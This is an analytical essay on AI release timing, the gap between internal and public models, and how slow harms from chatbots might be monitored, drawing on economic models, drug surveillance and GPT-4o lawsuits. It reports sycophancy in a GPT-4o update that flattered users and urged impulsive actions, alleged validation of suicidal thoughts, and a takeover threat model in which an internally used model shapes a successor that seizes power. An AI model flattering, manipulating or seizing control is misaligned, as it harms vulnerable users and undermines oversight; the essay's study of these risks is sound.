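When a company delays a model's release, its employees usually use the model every day while the public waits. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, bases its argument on this difference in access. The author worries mainly about an AI that takes power from humans, and describes the danger in two steps. First, a company uses a model internally to develop a more capable one. Then it releases the more capable model, which takes over if it is willing and able. Safety tests before release address the second step. But the new model's goals depend on the model that built it, so the company may already have made the decisive mistake by the time anyone runs those tests.

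In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that testing before release suits products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer.

The rest of the essay is about the risks of public models falling far behind internal ones. If that happens, AI may advance faster than the public and governments can understand or react to it. A few people in one company also gain power over everyone else, and outside safety researchers have to study outdated models. The author thinks giving access to selected partners solves little of this, because it doesn't show the wider public what AI can do. The author tentatively recommends that a company not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use.

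The author concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term and might be a useful first step towards limits on internal use. The author also accepts that public release helps rivals speed up their own research, which may be its biggest disadvantage. The recommendation is compatible with several of the waiting periods proposed later in 2026, which leave companies free to release. In a footnote, the author prefers an order close to Patel's, with public release before any use in AI research.

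This argument partly supports public use as a source of evidence about slow harms, because release gives researchers ordinary users to observe. The public can learn a model's capabilities within days, but learning how it affects people takes as long as the harm takes to form. The essay is about learning what models can do.

### The gap between internal and public models

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used a METR chart to measure the capability gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Brinton compared the best model of each kind on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on the chart's index, AECI, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Claude Fable was rolled back. The estimate covers one company and does not translate directly into months. It probably also understates the gap,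 because the chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and small teams may have had it earlier.

Release dates give a rough idea of how far public models lag behind internal ones. Anthropic's employees had the first version of Claude Mythos from 24 February. Patel treats Fable as its public counterpart, and Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days later. *Model access for third parties*, a forum essay, guesses that public models will lag by three to six months, and this one case fits.

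Even a few months with a model before its general release can be valuable to the company that built it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux said that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available, and that it had let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months.

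Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow for reasons mostly unrelated to safety. If AI progress speeds up, the same delay before release will mean a larger difference in capability. Preparing a public release also takes work that doesn't help internal research, such as building safeguards and interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies, and completing legal review. Companies may also fear that each new public model will provoke a political reaction, especially once models start to replace whole jobs.

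Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think the strongest models should never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to stop releasing future frontier models, and some wanted to stop training them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

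The sources are anonymous, and it's unclear how many of their colleagues agree with them. But if the companies did stop releasing their best models, iterative deployment would break down. The public would either get no further improvements or eventually get several years' worth at once, without having adapted to the stages in between.

### Gans's model of learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows when it is worth adopting a technology early to find out whether it is harmful. In its model, a government chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, x₁ and x₂, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. If AI turns out to be harmful, it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. At the start, the government thinks AI is harmful with probability μ, and it gives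 the second period a weight of δ, slightly less than 1.

The main assumption is about how the government learns. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm comes to light before the second decision equals x₁. Full adoption reveals it for certain, and no adoption reveals nothing. If no harm appears, the government lowers its estimate from μ to

μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + (1 − μ)].

A government that couldn't learn would adopt AI only if the benefit exceeded the expected damage, b > μd. Now suppose it can learn from use and can also abandon AI later. If it adopts fully at once, it expects b − μd in the first period. In the second it stops if AI has proved harmful and otherwise gets the full benefit. The total is

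b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is positive as long as μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). This limit is higher than b/d, so it can be right to adopt AI despite expecting a loss at first. Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, the government should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to 39%. At 30%, for example, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 in the second, because by then it knows whether to continue.

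The result changes if adoption is irreversible, so that x₂ can't be lower than x₁. Bad news then protects only those who haven't yet adopted AI. The value of learning becomes proportional to x₁(1 − x₁), the chance of discovering the harm times the share of society that the discovery can still protect. This is zero if nobody uses AI and zero if everybody does. When a trial is worthwhile, its best size is

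x₁ = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)],

or full adoption if the formula gives more than 1. (Two of the solutions printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips. The formulas here follow from its payoffs.)

Gans compares this with what he calls "lab learning", where a harm comes to light with a fixed probability in each period, however few people use AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume lab learning in their case for gradual adoption. The two theories differ in this assumption, which determines whether a government learns anything by waiting. Both allow for irreversible adoption, which is a reason for more caution in each.

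With the same numbers as before, and a 50% chance that lab learning reveals a harm in the first period, the best first-period adoption is:

| Initial chance that AI is harmful | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full | full | full |
| 20% | full | 69% | full | none |
| 27% | full | 45% | none | none |
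| 35% | full | none | none | none |

If the government can learn about AI's harms in the lab, choosing no adoption means waiting one period and then adopting AI if no harm has come to light. It means never adopting AI if the government can learn only from use, because waiting would teach it nothing.

Gans thinks laboratories can find the direct effects of AI but will miss those that arise when people change their behaviour in response. In schools, for instance, AI may weaken pupils' motivation by making their work harder to assess, but it may also give them new ways to learn. A short trial would not show how these effects balance out, which is an argument for early release.

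Gans's results give less support to small steps than to early use. If adoption is reversible, the best choice is full adoption or none, never a small trial. Partial adoption is best only when exposure is hard to undo. A small step in Gans's model also means adoption by a small share of society, whereas each OpenAI release is a small step in capability that may reach hundreds of millions of people. For an irreversible harm, the best policy in Gans's model is closer to a staged release, with many people left unexposed until the evidence is in.

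### Small steps and slow harms

Gans assumes that any news from the first period arrives before the second decision. At OpenAI's pace, the next decision comes after about two months, probably before a slow harm has come to light. If full use has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm in time, early use still exposes everyone but tells the government little. In the reversible example, the highest acceptable chance of harm then falls from 39% to 26%, barely above the 25% that applies without any learning.

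A lack of observed harm also becomes easy to misread. A government that estimates a 30% chance of harm and sees none for two months should lower its estimate only to 28%. If it wrongly believed that any harm would have appeared by then, it would lower the estimate to zero and confidently release the next model. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that developers could make this mistake, since reports of misuse arrived quickly while the effects on jobs were still unclear after 21 months.

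Supporters can reply that a late warning is better than none, and that a model with no ordinary users produces no warning, however long the wait. Once a warning comes, a company that releases every two months can get a correction to its users sooner than one that releases every nine, if it knows how to correct the fault. This is a good argument against keeping models from the public while their developers study them, but a weaker one against the gated schedule, under which people also use the model for nine months and four further models don't arrive in the meantime.

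Small increases in harm can also add up unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises the number of users who become dependent on it by 3%, and the developer's studies can detect only differences of 5% or more. Every model passes a comparison with the one before, but after six releases, about a year at OpenAI's pace, the number has risen by 19%. The developer could catch this by comparing each new model with one from a year earlier, if the old model still exists and some people have kept using it.

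The usual reply is that a single large release would bring the whole 19% at once and leave no chance to react partway. *Beware delaying public deployment* also warns that if delays led to a sudden jump in public capabilities, society might be less prepared than after continuous improvement. That seems right when the alternative is one big jump, but smaller steps don't necessarily slow the overall change. If a developer halves its steps and releases twice as often, society has to absorb just as much change each year. A school that rewrites its exams once a year does so whether one new model came out that year or six. Altman's remark that adaptation takes time is therefore a reason to limit the total pace, which frequent releases don't do by themselves.

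Exposure is the hardest problem to answer because correcting a model doesn't always undo the harm already done. In the table, a 35% chance of harm justifies full adoption if people can recover, but no adoption if they can't. Supporters of frequent release can still argue for a limited trial at lower risks, such as 20% or 27%, because the government would never find out whether the technology was safe without one.

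Supporters of frequent releases can also point to what people lose by waiting. Gans cites studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience, and every month of delay postpones such gains. Altman wants to use new models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure as the models get better at finding weaknesses. Delay could itself cause harm if attackers got equally capable models first. In Gans's terms, people lose b − μd in a period without AI, which is the benefit minus the expected harm, and this is a net loss when the chance of harm is low.

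That figure overstates the loss from delaying one model in a series, because users keep the previous one. They lose only the difference between the two, which may be small for a student who wants help with an essay and large for a security team that needs to find a flaw before an attacker does. Likewise, a new model adds only the harm that its predecessor wasn't already causing. Users therefore lose little from a delay when a new version mainly makes a chatbot more engaging, a change that could also plausibly make people more dependent on it.

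## The case for watching society rather than each model

Waiting periods and frequent small releases are both meant to help judge one model at a time. Supporters of a third view would instead follow people, schools and employers for years, whatever models they use, and look for changes such as pupils learning less or employees losing skills. Nobody has to keep a model in service for this kind of study, so the release cadence matters much less. A study of school pupils that began in August 2025 would still be observing the same pupils now, even though it would have spanned eight OpenAI models.

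### The pace of adoption

The main argument for this view comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on the essay, divides the path from invention to social change into four stages. First, developers find new methods, such as large language models. Second, companies turn the methods into products. Third, some people start to use the products. Fourth, organisations, laws and habits adapt.

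Each stage has its own speed limit and needs its own measurements. Benchmarks measure methods, and experiments show whether a product improves its users' work. Surveys track early use, and economic statistics track adaptation. A new release mainly affects methods and products. Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades, as it did when factories had to reorganise their work around electric motors.

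In a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers need not worry so much about the speed of development. Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, which leaves many chances to influence both. They also think social effects are much harder to predict than technical progress, so they want institutions that can react quickly to surprises. This requires much better measurement of what is happening now.

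Consumers, however, have taken up chatbots quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 700 million by August 2025, according to figures cited in *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025). Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed Americans for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) and found that they were adopting generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet.

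Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a capability is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. Narayanan also points out that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

These figures are good evidence about workplaces, but less reassuring about people who already use a chatbot every day. The guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose automatically between quick and thinking models. Users didn't have to learn or decide anything. Adoption may take years, but a developer can change a chatbot overnight for everyone who already uses it.

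Some harms can also arise without any change in an organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbot conversations) surprised most observers. The pace of adoption therefore seems a poor guide to harms that arise from one person's use of an app, though a good one to harms that work through employers and schools.

### How medicine watches drugs

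Medicine has long watched for slow harms after a drug's release. Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, as the medical news site MDedge reported. Such trials usually miss side effects that are rare or take years to develop. Regulators accept this limitation and collect reports of suspected reactions once doctors start prescribing the drug.

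In a 2017 study, Downing and colleagues measured how often this later surveillance finds safety problems. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and public safety communications. At least one of these affected 71 products, or 32%. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years, long enough for an AI developer releasing a model every two months to release 25 successors.

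The FDA sometimes approves cancer drugs early, on preliminary evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. These drugs treat very ill patients under close medical supervision, which may partly explain why problems were found sooner.

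Both studies offer some support for releasing first and watching afterwards. Only three of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals, and the FDA withdrew only two of the 52 cancer drugs for safety reasons. In most cases doctors went on using the drug with a better warning, and patients would have gone without a useful treatment if the FDA had waited four years to approve it.

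Regulators can pool reports on a drug from many patients over many years because a tablet taken in the fourth year contains the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trial. The comparison with AI fails because, according to *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026), updates alter a model between one observation and the next. A chatbot also adapts to each user, so two people who use the same version on the same day don't receive the same treatment.

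AI use is also harder to trace than drug use. Harm from a drug can lead to an official report, and a doctor's advice goes into the patient's file. But *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that only the company running a chatbot can see the conversations. Researchers have no routine way to collect them.

Several authors nevertheless want to copy parts of the drug system. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends the system because it covers a product as people actually use it, and because a regulator rather than the manufacturer can run the reporting. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests extending the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected drug reactions, to mental health harms from AI. Patients usually know the name of their medicine, but many ChatGPT users probably couldn't name the version they were using six months ago. The reports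 would therefore be better evidence about chatbots in general than about any one model.

### What the existing instruments can see

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of Claude conversations from the company's own records by the kind of work and by whether people hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. It can show, for instance, that programmers are delegating more of their work, but not whether they can still write the code themselves.

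Company records also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They instead used a national survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among those without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Users and non-users therefore differ in education, which affects health and income with or without AI, and researchers have to account for this before attributing harms to AI.

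Incident databases collect reports of particular events, mostly from the news. The largest, run by the OECD, lists over 17,000. The better-known AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI Incident Database on self-driving cars, which can be checked against independent records. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year.

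The database matched these records poorly. It listed at most four incidents a month, while the official count reached 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for late reporting. When the researchers sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

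Incident databases also don't record how much the systems were used, which is needed to calculate a rate. In California, the number of incidents stayed flat while the cars drove more miles, so the rate per mile appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant. For chatbots, a database might show twice as many incidents because the models had become more dangerous, because twice as many people were using them, or because journalists had become more interested.

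The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of infrastructure, to the European Commission's AI Office. This should capture some cases that never reach the news. But somebody must first notice an incident and suspect that a model caused it. That might happen after a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot. It is less likely with a gradual decline in the writing of 100,000 pupils, because there is no single date or obvious victim to report.

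*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for these models also requires monitoring after release. In practice, such monitoring draws on incidents and on data about how people use models and applications, so it could in principle detect gradual changes.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for finding harms from AI in what people write about their own experience. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, used one of the company's language models to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 posts about such harms and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

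In a check of 100 posts, the model found 97% of those about harm, but 30% of the posts it selected were not about harm. If the whole collection has the same error rate, about 170,000 of its 575,000 posts don't belong. Many of the others are ordinary complaints, and "user frustration" is by far the largest category.

The main advantage of watching society is speed. Posts expressing grief over a lost AI companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Both rises were visible within days. Replacing the model caused this harm, so a longer service life would have postponed it, and a faster release cadence would make it more frequent.

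The method is much weaker for slow harms. It can shorten the detection lag only if people notice what is happening to them and connect it with AI. People who miss a chatbot know it at once, but a gradual loss of skill may go unnoticed. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the writer, and Rowe and colleagues found that posts about effects such as the concentration of power were too few to form a category. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the public.

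Developers publish few evaluations of their own after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 186 reports that developers issued at model release and 248 later sources. Only 37 of the later sources contained developers' results for their own models, so by this count about one in six of the developers' own publications came after release. The study covered properties such as bias, privacy and energy use, which an evaluator can measure without tracking users. It left out effects on people and institutions, so even the 37 later sources probably contain little about slow harms.

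Parikh and colleagues propose following the same people over time as a better way to study such harms. In their example, researchers recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression. They record each participant's chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new episodes of depression. They adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships. They still have to account for participants who turn to a chatbot because they are already becoming depressed, and for changes to the chatbots during the year.

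### What researchers can attribute, and to what

Suppose such a study finds that regular chatbot users have a higher risk of some harm, and that they used five successive models for two months each. If one month on model i adds hᵢ percentage points to a person's risk, the total increase after ten months is

2(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅).

If the researchers measure an increase of two points, they know that the five monthly effects add up to one point. Each model may have contributed 0.2 points, or one model may have contributed the whole point. Recruiting more people doesn't help if the developer switched everyone between models on the same days, because they all had the same exposure.

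Separating the effects of different models requires comparing people who used different ones. Some people use a rival's chatbot, and some programmers stay on an old version, but they chose to do so and may differ from other users in ways that affect their risk. A developer could avoid this bias by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old model.

Parikh and colleagues suggest treating a change of version as a natural experiment, in which researchers compare people before and after it. This works well for fast effects, such as the grief that Rowe and colleagues observed, but less well for a harm that takes about six months to appear. If some people develop the harm after four months and others after eight, the effects of successive versions overlap, and researchers see a gradual rise that they can't divide among the models.

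When people use several chatbots, harm from any one of them is even harder to detect. Suppose only one chatbot is harmful and its users spend half their chatbot time on another. If harm is proportional to use, the difference in harm between its users and everyone else falls by half, and a study needs about four times as many people to detect it.

*An Echo Chamber of One* raises the possibility of secure conversation logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, for reviewing a chatbot's part in a harmful act. Logs would show which model someone used and what it wrote. They would be most useful after a single disastrous conversation. When a harm builds up over hundreds of ordinary conversations, logs can't show how the person would have fared with a different model or none.

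Researchers can learn more about the effects of AI in general than about those of any single model, because they can add up a person's use across every model. They can test whether heavy users do worse than similar people who use AI little, and whether the difference grows with years of use. They can also compare schools or regions that adopted AI at different times. Drug regulators sometimes draw conclusions about a whole class of drugs in a similar way. In 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning on all antidepressants after combined trials of several of them showed a higher risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young patients.

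A general result of this kind is an average over the models people used. If only one of five models is harmful and people divide their time equally among them, the average effect is a fifth of the harmful model's. The result also describes past models, so it does not directly show whether the latest one has the same fault.

Even the general effect can be hidden in the data if AI harms people who don't use it. If employers stop trusting written job applications, for instance, users and non-users both suffer, and comparing them may show no difference. Researchers then have to compare whole industries or regions, which gives them far fewer cases. They also need measurements from before AI became common in each one. More than half of American adults already use AI, so many of those measurements had to be made years ago.

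### Monitoring without the power to stop a release

Unlike a soak period, monitoring society doesn't hold back releases while the evidence comes in. Even if a survey finds in year three that pupils are learning less, nothing obliges developers to delay their next release.

Abraham and colleagues show that the course of a harm depends heavily on whether somebody can act to stop it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its self-driving tests. With deepfakes, the researchers' statistical method detected a rise in risk that they estimate began in March 2022, about a year before the number of reported incidents surged. But no company or regulator could recall the software, because anonymous users had already copied it thousands of times, and by their estimate the risk was still high 43 months after it rose. The leading closed models are more like the cars,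 because a few companies run them on their own servers and can switch them off.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes linking monitoring directly to enforcement. Evaluators who are financially independent of the developers would watch for slow harms such as dependence and loss of skills. They would compare users with others at the same stage of life, because an unusually long session might be harmless for an adult but a sign of dependence in an adolescent. They would report serious findings to regulators as well as to the companies, and a single severe case could be enough. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

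Regulators can be slow to act even when they have the legal power to do so. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for drugs introduced after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first report of a harmful reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. Regulators took this long even though they knew which drug to withdraw. An AI regulator with good evidence of a slow harm might not know which model to restrict, and the models most likely to have caused it might already be out of service.

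Evidence about AI in general is more useful for rules that apply to every model. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, introduced restrictions for users under 18 in October 2025. A government could require the same of all such companies, and a school could move its essay exams into a supervised room. Neither would need to know which model had caused the problem, and both measures would still apply when the next model arrived.

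## How long harms from AI models have taken to show

Chatbots have been widely used for four years, but the evidence on how soon their harms appeared is patchy. A few cases can be dated to the day, while others rest on a single experiment or on accusations not yet tested in court.

### A fault recognised within days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The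 episode lasted five days, and OpenAI released no successor in that time.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

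The update passed OpenAI's usual checks before launch. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the automated and A/B test results and launched the update.

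A longer A/B test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring approval and people approve of flattery. Another month of the same data might have made the update look even better. A direct test for sycophancy could have found the fault before anyone used the model. OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI took five days to recognise and remove the model's bad behaviour. Nobody measured how the behaviour affected the people who encountered it. The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the most serious accusations against that model cover a much longer period.

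### GPT-4o from release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That August, OpenAI wrote in its safety report that some testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company considered these cases harmless but wanted to study the effects over longer periods.

In May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that users had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A soak period in the summer of 2024 would therefore have included fewer of the people who were later most at risk, however carefully OpenAI had monitored its users.

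Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to the family's complaint, he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork seven months earlier, in September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to a summary by their law firm, Edelson PC (2026).

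OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its defence, filed in November, the company says that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Raine died two weeks before the flattering update came out, so the update can't have contributed. The flattery was obvious within days, and at the end of April OpenAI fixed it by restoring the earlier version, presumably the one Raine had been using. If the family is right, that version had a more dangerous fault that took longer to show.

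Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Ortutay (2025) reports in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. One plaintiff, a 48-year-old Canadian named Allan Brooks, says that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years and then changed without warning, drawing him into delusions. Brooks must have started with an older model, because GPT-4o was only 18 months old when he sued. The alleged harm appeared more than two years after he first used ChatGPT, but perhaps within weeks of the change he describes.

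In December the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself, also sued. Fortune (2025) reports that a related lawsuit describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o. A federal judge later let the estate's case continue alongside the one in state court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge reasoned that whether the model caused the killing and whether it caused the suicide are partly separate questions. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about causation.

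On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health (count from Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The cases share questions of law and fact (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*), so the court will handle their pretrial stages together. Like the federal ruling, the order was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the alleged harms.

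More claims arrived after OpenAI had retired the model. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of deceiving people by calling its products safe when they were harmful. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three private suits. One is over a 15-year-old who died after three months of conversations with ChatGPT and, it says, had no history of mental illness. The other two plaintiffs allege psychosis after several months of use. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit later in October over a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her medication. If the claim is true, that harm came from bad advice and had little to do with attachment.

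Lawsuits can't show how common a harm is, or even that it exists. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 63,000 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A dozen cases are as compatible with no increase as with a 1% increase, which would mean about 630 more deaths a year and wouldn't be visible in national statistics.

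### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress on 27 October 2025, more than 17 months after it released GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be roughly 490,000 people out of 700 million users. About 0.15%, or roughly 1,050,000 people on the same base, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About the same number show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups.

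These findings describe what people write and don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and some may find it helpful. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the numbers, and that a system able to catch most real cases also flags some false ones. It gave no comparable figures for earlier years, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the shares had risen since GPT-4o came out.

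The company also had mental health clinicians compare its models' answers in difficult conversations. They judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. Pairs of clinicians agreed in 71% to 77% of cases, so the percentages are somewhat rough. The ratings are reasonable evidence that GPT-4o handled vulnerable people worse than a later model did, but they don't measure how many people were harmed as a result.

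GPT-5 also needed a correction. Its score on OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance improved from 0.507 out of 1 for the 15 August version to 0.976 for the 3 October version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI then made emotional reliance part of its standard tests for future releases. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued, had already listed safeguards in long conversations among the things to improve. A test made of short exchanges would miss safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on.

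### Withdrawal, return and retirement

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored the older model for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The removal set off the first of two surges of grief that Rowe and colleagues saw on Reddit. Over 18 months, they counted about 8,500 posts expressing this grief.

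OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it did this because newer models now offered the warmth that people had liked and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't mention the lawsuits in its notice. Programmers could still use the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By October 2025, OpenAI had already announced that it had begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models in response to the suspected harm.

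| Event | Date | Months after release | Successors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports signs of attachment among testers | August 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| Adam Raine dies | 11 April 2025 | 11 | 0 |
| Raine's parents sue | 26 August 2025 | 15 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI publishes prevalence figures | 27 October 2025 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 21 | 3 (GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2) |

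The count of successors is low because GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for almost 15 months. OpenAI released other models in that time, including o1 and GPT-4.5, but sold them alongside GPT-4o. At the current average of 67 days between releases, seven successors would have come out before the first lawsuit and nine before GPT-4o's retirement.

GPT-4o was in use for a long time, which is probably also why people could connect a slow harm with a particular model. Someone who talked to ChatGPT every evening in early 2025 was nearly always talking to GPT-4o. However, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, so the name covers several different versions.

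### Trials of loneliness and mood

An experiment can show what caused a harm better than a lawsuit can. In March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues), a four-week trial with 981 adults. They asked each participant to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects, which made nine groups.

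On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but spent less time with other people. Results differed little between the assigned groups. Participants who chose to use the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

The link between heavy use and loneliness has received the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence of cause. The researchers assigned the voice and the subject at random but let people decide how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, which makes the average changes hard to interpret. It lasted four weeks, compared with seven months in the Raine case, so it could have missed a dependence that takes half a year to form.

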